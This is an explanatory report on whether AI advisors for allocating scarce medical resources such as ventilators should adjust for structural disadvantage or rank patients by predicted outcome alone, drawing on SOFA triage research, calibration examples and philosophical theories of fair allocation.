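# Should AI that advises on scarce resources correct for structural disadvantage or predict outcomes neutrally?

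## Prediction, recommendation and disadvantage: the background

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in the United States and Europe feared they would not have enough ventilators for patients with COVID-19. *A Simple Ventilator Designed To Be Used in Shortage Crises* quotes early estimates that the United States would need between several hundred thousand and 1 million ventilators and had 60,000 to 160,000. The supply was uncertain because the last survey of US hospitals dated from 2010. It found about 62,000 full-featured machines, according to Tsai, Orav and colleagues (2022) in *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply*. States and hospital systems therefore wrote or revived rules for choosing among patients. Most of these rules scored patients on how sick they were and gave priority to those with the best predicted chance of survival.

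US hospitals generally did not activate their rationing rules, as Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) note in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*. Their own system, Yale New Haven Health, never activated its protocol. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Simulating crisis triage* that one academic health system in New York City came close to formal rationing without starting it. The system owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic and ventilated 2,365 patients between March and June 2020. Because every one of those patients got a ventilator, researchers have been able to use the records to see what happened to people whom a given rule would have turned away.

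The rules also led to an argument about structural disadvantage, meaning worse prospects that come from social conditions such as poverty, segregation or poor access to care. Tolchin and colleagues describe how, in the pandemic, people in marginalised groups more often held service jobs that they could not do from home, relied on public transport and lived in crowded housing, so more of them caught the virus. They had also had less preventive care, which left them with more diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease, and they fell more severely ill. A rule that favours the patients most likely to survive puts many of them further down the list, even if nobody at the hospital treats them differently. Whoever builds a system to rank people by their prospects has to decide whether to adjust the ranking for this disadvantage.

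### Score, tier and supply

Crisis standards of care are official rules for rationing treatment when an emergency overwhelms hospitals. Intensive care is usually first come, first served, but all the American standards instead favour the patients most likely to survive, according to Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. By May 2020, 26 states had published guidelines for allocating ventilators, and 15 of them used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment score, as Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*.

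That score is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. A clinician, or software reading the patient's record, gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. The points are based on routine measurements such as blood pressure, blood oxygen and platelet count. The total ranges from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient.

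Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA was meant to describe organ failure, not to forecast death. The 2025 update, SOFA-2, keeps the six systems and the 0 to 4 points but changes the thresholds. SOFA does track mortality across intensive care as a whole, but it did poorly in lung failure from COVID-19, the case the rules were for. Tolchin and colleagues cite research in which a patient's age alone predicted death better.

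Few guidelines ranked patients by the raw total. Most sorted scores into priority tiers, bands whose members count as equal when the hospital hands out machines. Miller and colleagues compared three widely copied systems:

| Priority tier | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| 2 | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| 4 | 12 or more | no such tier | 15 or more |

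Which tiers receive machines depends on supply. In a severe shortage there are enough only for tier 1, while in a mild one only the bottom tier goes without. A patient with a score of 7 misses out in a severe shortage under the Pennsylvania bands but is eligible under the other two, with the same organ function and the same chance of survival. Real guidelines diverged in this way. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a score of 6 and an illness likely to kill within a year, who would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania and high priority in New York. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* gives a similar result for a group of intensive care patients. One guideline put 4.3% of admissions in its lowest group and the other put 8.9%, and the people they placed there differed substantially.

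Tiers do separate patients by risk. In the 111,885 pre-pandemic intensive care stays that Miller and colleagues analysed, about 4% of patients in Pennsylvania's top tier died in hospital, compared with 12%, 24% and 50% in the successive tiers below. But the top tier held 68% of stays. If a hospital with that mix of patients had machines for only half of them, everyone in the top tier would be tied, and a tiebreaker would decide who got one. Six states broke ties by age first. Five considered first-come, first-served, which favours people who can get to a hospital quickly.

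### From a prediction to a recommendation

An allocation advisor is a score, statistical model or language model that recommends who should receive a scarce resource. SOFA combined with a tier table is a simple example. Newer advisors are in use or planned, mostly for resources other than ventilators. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI decides whether Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, will cover certain procedures, though the pilot is more about controlling costs than about shortage. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI in Britain's NHS app will direct patients to family doctors, pharmacies or emergency departments, and should reach 200,000 people in its first year. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Bhat, 2026) describes transplant doctors' discussions of models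 for matching organs and predicting survival. The clinical evidence for AI in emergency triage was still thin in 2025, when the review *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025) found no prospective clinical study of an AI triage system.

An allocation advisor predicts outcomes and recommends who should get a resource, and these two jobs are easy to confuse. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. The advisor predicts that Ana has a 60% chance of leaving hospital alive if she gets it and that Ben has a 70% chance if he does, so it recommends Ben. That recommendation also depends on the premise that the ventilator should go to the likelier survivor. If Ben would have a 50% chance without the ventilator and Ana only 5%, it adds 20 percentage points for him and 55 for her, and someone who cares about the difference it makes will choose Ana. Someone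 who thinks both have an equal claim will toss a coin. People who hold these three views can all accept the same predictions, so a more accurate model would not settle their disagreement.

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, using one predictive model whose accuracy never changed. Giving resources to the patients who stood to gain most from them achieved 18–25% more benefit than serving everyone above a risk threshold until the places ran out. The first rule could be expected to do better because it aimed at much the same benefit that the simulation measured, so the result does not prove that it is the right rule. But the size of the gap shows how much the allocation rule can matter, since the predictions were the same under both rules.

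Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe a whole decision system, not the prediction model inside it. A bank deciding on a loan considers the interest rate and its own strategy as well as the chance of repayment. The people who build the model and those who make the decision often work in different departments or even different companies. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues more bluntly that justice comes from choosing a suitable distribution rule and feeding it accurate predictions.

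The division is a little too simple, because whoever trains a model has already decided which outcome it predicts and which mistakes count most. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) makes this point about organ transplants, where a model can score well on a standard accuracy measure and still lead to bad allocations. It may put most pairs of patients in the right order but get the top of the list wrong, and the top is all that matters when there is one heart to give. So modellers do make some value judgements, but the data can't settle who has the stronger claim.

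In this report, "neutral prediction" means ranking people by predicted outcome alone, giving no weight to the causes of their prospects. This approach is neutral about those causes, but it rests on the moral premise that they should not count.

### Calibration and ranking

An AI that advises on allocation needs predictions that are both well calibrated and well ranked. Calibrated predictions match observed rates, so about 20% of the people given a 20% risk should have the outcome. Ranking concerns only the order of the predicted risks, and it is good when people who die had higher predicted risks than people who live.

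An invented example shows how they differ. A model sorts 200 patients from two districts into two groups, one with a 20% risk of death and the other with a 40% risk, and the hospital later counts the deaths.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from the east district | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| 50 from the east district | 40% | 20 | 40% |
| 50 from the west district | 20% | 5 | 10% |
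| 50 from the west district | 40% | 10 | 20% |

The model is calibrated for the east district but predicts twice the real risk for the west. It ranks patients correctly within each district, since those with higher predictions did die more often, so checking the order one district at a time would reveal no error. West-district patients lose out when the districts compete. A west-district patient with a predicted risk of 40% gets lower priority than an east-district patient at 20%, even though their real risk is the same.

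The reverse failure is also possible. A model that gave all 200 patients the average risk of 22.5% would predict the total number of deaths exactly but be useless for choosing among the patients.

Researchers usually report how well a score ranks patients as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the old SOFA. AUROC doesn't measure whether a score of 7 carries the same risk in every group, which is what calibration across groups means for SOFA, since it produces points and not percentages. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients died less often than White patients with equal scores.

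### Three meanings of "correcting for disadvantage"

People who want an advisor to correct for disadvantage may be asking for any of three things: repairing a wrong prediction, changing the target, or adjusting accurate predictions. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) provides much of the basis for distinguishing them. Paulus and Kent use "bias" only for faults in a model, its data or its sampling that make it perform worse for some group. They use "fairness" only for situations in which people compete, such as for organ transplants or intensive care beds, where every patient would like to rank high but not all can. Statisticians can check remedies for bias, but Paulus and Kent warn that fairness has no agreed definition.

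Repairing a prediction that is wrong for a group means changing it to match what happens to that group. In the example above, the hospital would halve the predicted risks for the west district. This gives the district no special advantage, and the hospital can check outcome records to find out whether the repair is needed. Even firm believers in neutral prediction should want the repair, because an unrepaired model fails to pick the patients most likely to survive.

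A model's target, the outcome it is built to predict, can be the wrong one even when its predictions are accurate. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes an American algorithm that chose people for preventive care programmes by using health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them, and they appeared healthier than White patients with the same conditions. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts of spending, the programme would have passed over sick people. The disparity went away when the developers stopped using cost. Data can show that cost and illness diverge, but which outcome the programme should serve is partly a question of values.

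Adjusting for disadvantage means giving disadvantaged people extra priority even where the predictions are accurate. The version of the University of Pittsburgh's guidelines that Walsh and colleagues simulated did this. Patients got 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for a score of 6 to 8, and so on up to 4 points, and those with the fewest points went first. Patients lost one point if their neighbourhood scored 8 or more on the Area Deprivation Index, a US ranking of small neighbourhoods by 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and housing. So a patient from such a neighbourhood with a SOFA score of 7 had the same number of points as a patient from elsewhere with a score of 5.

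The point does not change anyone's forecast. In Miller and colleagues' data, the bands those two patients come from had death rates of about 12% and 4%, which gives a rough idea of how much expected survival can be lost by adding the point when the two compete for one machine. Whether that loss is justified is a moral question that better prediction cannot resolve.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the three. Miller and colleagues found that the same SOFA score corresponded to different death rates in Black and White patients, which is a reason to repair the score. Tolchin and colleagues found that, among patients in hospital with COVID-19, Black patients had about 1.5 times the odds White patients had of reaching a SOFA score of 6 or more. Their main outcome was the score itself, so the finding is compatible with Black patients having been sicker on arrival. If they were, there is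 nothing to repair, and the case for giving them more priority is a case for adjusting. Both papers can be quoted for the claim that SOFA disadvantages Black patients, but their findings support different remedies.

Opponents of extra priority may also mistake a plain repair for favouritism and block it, leaving in place a model that is wrong by its own standard. Paulus and Kent point out that when two groups have different death rates, no realistic model can be calibrated for both and also have the same error rates in both. Even a repaired model will therefore look unfair by some measure, and choosing which measure matters takes a value judgement.

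Confusing the remedies can also produce bad rules. Suppose a hospital justifies the deprivation point by arguing that SOFA overstates Black patients' risk. The point would miss Black patients who live in better-off neighbourhoods and go to White patients in poor ones whose scores were already accurate. If the hospital later fixed the score but kept the point, it would be correcting the same error twice for some patients.

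## Deciding what the allocation should achieve

We can't judge whether an allocation advisor ranks people well without first deciding what the ranking is for. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, reject the view that this is a medical matter and that scarce treatment should simply follow "medical need". Clinical facts can show how long a transplant patient is likely to live, but whether a longer expected life strengthens that patient's claim to the organ is a value judgement. Earlier allocators made such judgements in very different ways. In the 1940s an expert committee gave penicillin, then a new drug, to American soldiers before civilians and favoured soldiers who would return to duty quickly. In the 1960s committees in Seattle allocated dialysis partly by social worth, which helped parents and churchgoers.

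### A worked example and a formula

Suppose that 20 patients need a ventilator and the hospital has 10. Nobody survives without one, and the AI accurately predicts each patient's chance of surviving with one. Half the patients come from a better-off area and half from a worse-off area, where structural disadvantage has left more people with a low chance.

| Area | Patients with an 80% chance on a ventilator | Patients with a 50% chance on a ventilator |
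|---|---|---|
| Better-off | 6 | 4 |
| Worse-off | 4 | 6 |

If the hospital ranks patients by their chance of survival, the ten with an 80% chance get the machines and on average eight people live. If it draws lots, every patient has an even chance of getting a machine, and the average falls to 6.5.

| Rule | Machines (better-off / worse-off) | Expected survivors, better-off area | Expected survivors, worse-off area | Total |
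|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by chance | 6 / 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Lottery | 5 / 5 on average | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The lottery evens out the machines but saves 1.5 fewer lives. The worse-off area gets one more machine on average but has slightly fewer survivors, because more than half of its machines now go to patients with a 50% chance of survival. So someone who wants equal shares of the machines would choose a different rule here from someone who wants the most survivors in the worse-off area.

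Most of the aims that philosophers and doctors have proposed fit into one formula. Give each patient a predicted benefit, *b*, which is their chance of survival with a ventilator minus their chance without one. Then give each patient a weight, *w*, for how much a unit of benefit to that person counts. With *n* ventilators, choose the *n* patients for whom this sum is largest:

*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

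If everyone needs a machine for about the same time, the advisor can multiply each patient's benefit by their weight, sort the results and go down the list until the machines run out. If some patients need a machine for much longer than others, the advisor should also divide by the time each patient needs. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* gives the example of one group that needs ventilation for six weeks and another that needs it for two. If their chances of survival are equal, the hospital saves three times as many people by treating the second group.

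Under neutral prediction, every weight is 1. In the example, nobody survives without a machine, so each patient's benefit equals their predicted chance of survival with one, and the formula gives the same answer as ranking patients by that chance.

Leaving weights out of an allocation formula is a moral choice, because it gives every patient a weight of 1. The programmer has decided that a ten-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival matters equally regardless of the patient's age, how long they have been ill, or whether their poor prognosis is due to bad luck or the closure of the nearest clinic. That decision may be right, but hospital records can't establish that a weight of 1 is better than, say, 1.2.

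"Unweighted" is also ambiguous, because an advisor with no explicit weights in its code could count either lives or years of life equally. Persad and colleagues describe a choice between saving one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. An advisor that counts every life equally saves the three older people. An advisor that counts every year of life equally saves the 20-year-old, because 60 years is more than 30.

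The case for equal weights is still strong. Parfit (1978) wrote in *Innumerate Ethics*, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On this view, when a rescuer cannot save everyone, equal concern for each person means saving the larger number. Unequal weights are also hard to explain to the person who loses by them. Suppose Carla has a weight of 1.5 and a 60% chance of survival, while Dan has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance. Carla gets the ventilator because her score is 0.9 and Dan's is 0.8. The hospital would have to tell Dan's family that his survival counted for less than hers, and anyone who favours unequal weights needs a reason they could give that family.

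### The most lives, or the most years of life

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, so for them the weights are 1 by definition. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) applied the theory to COVID-19 in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, which opens with the claim that "There are no egalitarians in a pandemic." They argue that when need far exceeds supply, no policy can treat all citizens equally, and a government that doesn't think carefully about consequences may allow a huge number of preventable deaths.

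Utilitarians still have to decide what to add up. Counting lives avoids comparing one person's future with another's. Counting years of life reflects the greater gain from saving someone who will live longer, but it favours the young. *Refined utilitarianism in practice*, which discusses Britain's National Health Service, notes that pure utilitarianism would treat a 20-year-old before an 85-year-old if everything else were equal.

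Health economists often go further and count quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which discount years in poor health. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that rates life with moderate mobility problems at 0.85 of full health, so 10 such years count as 8.5 healthy ones. They object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else. An advisor that maximises QALYs would give disabled people a lower score for the same chance of survival, even if it weighted every QALY equally.

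For ventilators, the choice between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years may matter less in practice than in philosophical argument. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* compared several triage rules on simulated patients and found that the rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years on average. A rule based on age did best on both measures. These results are for whole populations, and the two aims can still conflict when two patients need the same ventilator.

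The strongest objection to maximising is that it ignores how the benefits are spread. In the worked example, ten people who would have an even chance of living with a machine are left with no chance, and six of them come from the worse-off area. Even if the two groups' chances were 51% and 50%, the ranking would give every machine to the first group, for an expected gain of a tenth of a life over giving them all to the second. Maximising lives or years also ignores that some people have already had much less of what is being maximised. Persad and colleagues ask why an extra year should go to someone who has already lived many years when it could go to someone who would otherwise die having lived few.

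### Equal chances

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up losses across people. He imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five others who need a fifth each. Most people think the five should obviously have it, since five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose his life, and David would lose as much. Nobody suffers the loss of five lives. Similarly, many people can have mild headaches without anyone having a migraine. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person a 50% chance. He would do the same if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one.

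Taurek also supported this by arguing that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If David may put his own life ahead of the five, he reasoned, then a third party may take David's side too, so there can't be a general duty to save the greater number.

Parfit answered both arguments. People may give some priority to their own lives, he wrote, but that permission is personal and doesn't extend to a stranger who has nothing to lose. This reply is especially strong for a hospital or an allocation advisor, which has no life of its own at stake and no friend among the patients. On adding up suffering, he pointed out that a person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches of their own to be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, the total suffering is about the same. Taurek evidently understood such a sum within one life, and Parfit could not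 see why it would make no sense across several.

Some critics reject the coin toss without adding up lives. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who argued that someone who tosses a coin between saving one person and saving any larger number acts as they would if there were one person on each side, so the extra people make no difference to what they do.

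*Save the Five* gives a newer argument, starting from a premise that even Taurek's followers should accept. If a rescuer can raise one person's odds of living without making anyone else worse off, the rescuer ought to do so. Suppose a die has already picked which of six people will be stranded on a small island, while the other five will be on a large one. Nobody knows the result, and there is one rescue ship. For each person, sending the ship to the large island gives her a 5/6 chance of rescue, and sending it to the small island gives her 1/6, so for her sake we should send it to the large island. Since this holds for all six people, the ship should go to the five.

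This works only while nobody knows who will be where, and a triage officer does know each patient's prognosis. But hospitals write their policies in advance, and Taurek himself conceded that people who own a rescue resource in common could all agree beforehand to a policy of saving the most people, because none of them knows whether he will end up among the few or the many. Hospital ventilators seem to be such a resource.

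Structural disadvantage weakens the agreement, because people in a worse-off area know beforehand that their prospects are more likely to be poor. In the example, someone who did not know their area would have a 40% chance of survival under ranking and 32.5% under the lottery, and would choose ranking. Someone from the worse-off area would have 32% under ranking and 31% under the lottery, and would narrowly prefer ranking too. But if the better-off area had seven patients with an 80% chance and the worse-off area had three, a resident of the worse-off area would have 24% under ranking and 29.5% under the lottery, and would have good reason to refuse ranking. Whether everyone could agree to neutral prediction in advance depends on how unequal the areas are, and a builder can calculate that from local data.

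In *Selecting people randomly (Broome, 1984)*, John Broome argued that a utilitarian cannot properly explain why it sometimes seems fair to choose at random. He explained it by saying that people have claims, and that fairness means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. A hospital that cannot divide a ventilator among patients can still give each of them a chance of getting it. On this account, patients with equal claims should have equal odds, and patients with unequal claims should enter a weighted lottery, where a stronger claim brings better odds.

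On Broome's account, candidates who all get the same amount are treated perfectly fairly, even if they all get nothing. He accepted this awkward consequence, and *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness "is only a relative matter". A hospital that withheld its ventilators from all 20 patients would treat them fairly in this sense. So fairness can't be the only aim, and someone has to decide how many lives it is worth. Setting the odds is also hard, since there is no obvious way to measure one claim as 1.3 times as strong as another.

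Supporters of a lottery must also decide whether to equalise patients' chances of getting a machine or their chances of surviving. With even odds of getting a machine in the example, a patient who would have an 80% chance of surviving on one has a 40% chance overall, and a patient who would have a 50% chance on one has 25% overall. To give everyone the same chance of surviving, the hospital would have to give the sicker patients about a 62% chance of a machine and the others about 38%. Everyone would then have a 31% chance of surviving, and 6.2 people would live on average.

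There are good practical reasons to use lotteries in a smaller role. Persad and colleagues note that they are quick, need little information and are hard to corrupt, but find it inappropriate to choose at random between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends a compromise in which numbers count, but a coin toss may be right when the difference is tiny, as between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. British pandemic planners wrote a similar rule into official guidance, which gives people with equal chances of benefiting an equal chance of treatment, according to *The Ethical Principles in Ethical Guidance Documents during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. If the hospital in the example had nine machines, it would apply this rule by drawing lots among the ten patients at 80%.

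### Priority to the worst off

Parfit defended counting everyone equally when choosing between different numbers of people who face the same harm. Later, in *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) described the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, so the same benefit can matter more for one person than for another.

He took an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. In the city, where the second child could get special treatment, the children's wellbeing would be 20 and 10. In the suburbs it would be 25 and 9. A utilitarian picks the suburbs, because the total there is 34 rather than 30. The city leaves the healthy child 5 units worse off and the other child 1 unit better off, so a parent who chooses it must give the second child's benefit more than five times as much weight.

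That parent might simply think it unfair that one child is worse off than the other, but this differs from the Priority View, as Parfit's "levelling down" objection shows. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, though it would help nobody. Someone who holds the Priority View avoids this conclusion because they care about how badly off people are in absolute terms, not about the gap between them. The lottery in the example raises a milder form of the same problem. It narrows the gap between the areas from 1.6 survivors to 0.3, but each area has fewer survivors than under ranking. Someone who cares only about the gap would see an improvement, while someone who gives priority to the worse-off area would see a loss, although the lottery does help the individual patients with a 50% chance.

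The Priority View doesn't specify how much priority worse-off people should get. Parfit said that the priority is not absolute, so a large enough benefit to a better-off person can outweigh it, but that there may be no precise answer to how large. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Persad and colleagues quote, similarly wrote that justice for a deprived person requires "merely that he should receive more", without saying how much more. An allocation advisor needs a specific weight, so whoever sets it has to choose a figure.

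They also have to decide who counts as worst off. One answer is whoever is sickest now, which is the rule in emergency departments and many organ programmes. People feel a strong pull to rescue someone who is about to die, and a healthier patient may recover without help or get another chance later. But Persad and colleagues reject the rule outright for lasting shortages. Giving a liver to someone who is acutely ill today may doom a person with progressive liver disease who will be just as ill next year, when livers will still be scarce. They also report that some transplant centres misrepresented or temporarily altered their patients' condition to move them up the waiting list. In the ventilator example, the rule can't separate the 20 patients, because all of them will die without a machine. If the hospital instead read "sickest" as "least likely to survive on a ventilator", it would save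 only five people, three fewer than by ranking. The worse-off area would get six of the ten machines but have only 3.0 expected survivors, compared with 3.2 under ranking.

Another answer is the youngest, who will have had the shortest lives if they die. Persad and colleagues find this more defensible than giving priority to women, poor people or minorities, because a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds treats everyone the same over a whole life, since every 65-year-old was once 25. But following the rule strictly would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong, and would shut out older people altogether.

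The remaining answer is the person whose life as a whole has gone worst, so poverty and years of poor health count. In his reply to Taurek, Parfit gave a reason for looking at whole lives. Suppose many people were in agony yesterday while one person had only minor pain, and today they face the reverse. It would be a mistake to call the one person worst off just because his day will be worse, since past suffering counts too. By the same reasoning, a patient who has spent decades in poor health in a deprived area has a claim that today's blood test doesn't show.

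This version of the Priority View best supports giving weight to structural disadvantage, but it is also the hardest to apply. A 25-year-old from a comfortable family has had fewer years than a 60-year-old who has been poor and often ill since childhood, but the 60-year-old may have had a worse life. Hospitals don't record how people's lives have gone, so an advisor would have to rely on a stand-in such as the Area Deprivation Index. That index ranks neighbourhoods against one another, but applying the Priority View requires knowing how badly off a person is in absolute terms.

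### Opportunity and luck

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. He called this fair equality of opportunity. Norman Daniels extended the principle to medicine in *Just Health Care* (1985). He argued that illness narrows the range of lives open to a person, so a society that owes its members fair opportunity also owes them health care. This directly supports correcting for disadvantage. If two people would have had the same chance of surviving pneumonia had they grown up on the same street, ranking them by their actual chances makes which of them lives depend on class.

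Rawls's principles are hard to apply to scarce resources because he designed them for the basic institutions of a society, such as schools, courts and the tax system. Persad and colleagues note that he did not think the strict order of priority he gave those principles had to apply to specific resources. Giving a patient a ventilator cannot make up for thirty years of missed check-ups. In a 1994 essay on unsolved rationing problems, Daniels said that general theories of justice, including his own, did not settle how to weigh fair chances against best outcomes or how much priority the sickest should have. He turned instead to fair procedures, with public reasons and a right of appeal. Persad and colleagues agree that a fair procedure is necessary but deny that it is enough, because a committee can follow every step and still choose a bad rule.

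Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Parfit quotes one of them, G. A. Cohen, who wrote that the purpose of egalitarianism is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage". Nobody chooses the neighbourhood they are born in, so luck egalitarians have a clear case for helping a patient whose prospects were lowered by where they were born.

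Suppose one patient has a 50% chance because of untreated high blood pressure in a district with few doctors, and another has the same chance because of an inherited heart condition. Neither patient chose the cause, so a luck egalitarian has the same reason to help both, which makes it hard to defend a weight for structural disadvantage alone. Parfit distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Some think undeserved inequality is bad however it arose. Others object only to inequality that comes from wrongdoing, which gives them a reason to single out disadvantage that society caused. The second group must explain why a hospital should correct an injustice that it may not have committed. One reply is that a hospital compounds the injustice if it ranks people by prospects that the injustice has lowered.

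Luck egalitarians also face a problem with patients' choices. If involuntary disadvantage earns extra priority, chosen disadvantage seemingly does not, so an advisor would have to judge whether a smoker's lung disease was their own fault. But smoking and diet depend partly on where people live. Persad and colleagues warn that checking whether patients lived healthily could require slow, intrusive and demeaning inquiries. A model could infer the answer from medical records without interviewing patients, but it could easily be wrong.

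### Mixed frameworks

Each of these aims faces serious objections, so most practical proposals combine several. Persad and colleagues assess eight simple principles and separate those that are merely incomplete from those that let irrelevant facts affect the allocation. A lottery is incomplete because it ignores prognosis, but it can be part of a good system. They exclude first come, first served because in practice it rewards wealth, connections and free time.

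Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel propose the complete lives system, which considers youth, prognosis and the number of lives saved, and uses lotteries to choose between roughly equal candidates. In a public health emergency, it also gives priority to people who can help save others. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, while infants and older people get less. They argue that adolescents have received years of care and education that an early death would waste, and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out.

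The system fits the formula, with a weight that depends on age and a benefit that depends on prognosis. It deliberately gives no extra weight for poverty. Persad and colleagues say that poor adolescents should count the same as wealthy ones, even though injustice may have left them with less investment. The system therefore does not penalise poor adolescents for having received less. However, it does not correct for the lower chances of survival that poverty may have caused, so it would still rank many of them lower on prognosis.

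The philosophers Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar criticised the system for discriminating against children and for giving too little guidance in central cases. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied that the two sides were closer than they seemed, although Kerstein and Bognar wanted to treat the sickest first and to consider quality of life. The complaint about guidance is serious for anyone building an AI advisor. Persad and colleagues had described their system as a framework, not an algorithm, but software needs an exact number for how many points of survival chance should offset the age difference between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old.

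In 2020, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues produced an allocation framework for COVID-19. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists its four values: maximise benefits, treat people equally, reward and promote usefulness to others, and give priority to the worst off. It adds that a hospital using the framework must still decide whether "benefits" means lives or life-years. A later list by Emanuel and Persad, reproduced in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*, has five values. One of them, mitigating disadvantage, calls for giving preference to people disadvantaged by income, race, ethnicity, religion or other characteristics. This was a change from 2009, when Persad and Emanuel found priority for the young more appealing than priority for the poor or for minorities. The list still doesn't specify how much weight disadvantage should get relative to benefit.

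Instructing a language model to be "just" doesn't settle what the allocation should achieve. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 language models 208 invented but clinically realistic cases, each with two defensible next steps. They distinguished four meanings of justice: meeting the greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally and maximising total benefit. The models generally preferred justice to other medical values, and they favoured equal shares over need. A single kidney can be shared equally only by drawing lots. Yet Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that the models they tested, a partly different set, rarely chose a coin toss between two patients even when that was an option.

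## Choosing what to predict

The formula for sharing out ventilators needs a measure of how much each patient would benefit, and somebody has to choose it. It could be the chance of leaving hospital alive, the chance of being alive in five years, or the years of life gained. This choice can favour or disfavour a group even if the model then predicts the chosen measure without error.

### How the time horizon changes the ranking

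Suppose that Eva and Frank both need a ventilator. Each would have a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive with one and no chance without. Afterwards, Eva's risk of dying would be 2.5% in each later year. Frank's would be 5%, because his diabetes went untreated for years in a district with few doctors. He also has lasting mobility problems, so the British quality-of-life scale would count each of his years as 0.85. If every forecast is exactly right, the usual targets compare them like this:

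| Target | Eva | Frank | Eva's figure divided by Frank's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to discharge | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| Alive one year after discharge | 68.3% | 66.5% | 1.03 |
| Alive five years after discharge | 61.7% | 54.2% | 1.14 |
| Expected life-years | 27.3 | 13.3 | 2.05 |
| Expected quality-adjusted life-years | 27.3 | 11.3 | 2.41 |

The life-year figures assume, for simplicity, that each person's yearly risk never changes.

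An advisor that predicts survival to discharge can't distinguish Eva from Frank, but one that predicts life-years ranks Eva far ahead. Her chance of surviving each further year is 97.5% and Frank's is 95%, so after *t* years she is (0.975/0.95)ᵗ times as likely as he is to be alive. That ratio is 1.03 after one year, 1.14 after five and 1.68 after twenty.

Predictions of long-term survival often reflect more of the harm done by disadvantage, such as poverty or disability, than short-term predictions do. Whether someone survives the next three weeks depends heavily on the acute illness. Over the following decades chronic disease matters more, and it depends partly on income, housing and access to a doctor. Some disabilities also shorten life without making an infection much harder to survive.

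The forecast is correct. Frank will, on average, live fewer years than Eva, so she should get the ventilator if the goal is to save the most years of life. The objection has to be a moral one, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) makes it. This version of the Pittsburgh guidelines uses only two predictions: the patient's chance of surviving to discharge, and whether the patient has an end-stage illness that doctors expect to be fatal within a year, even if the patient recovers from the acute one. Without the one-year test, a patient who went home and died a month later would count as a full success. The guidelines cite the American rules for lung transplants, which also consider one-year survival, as a precedent.

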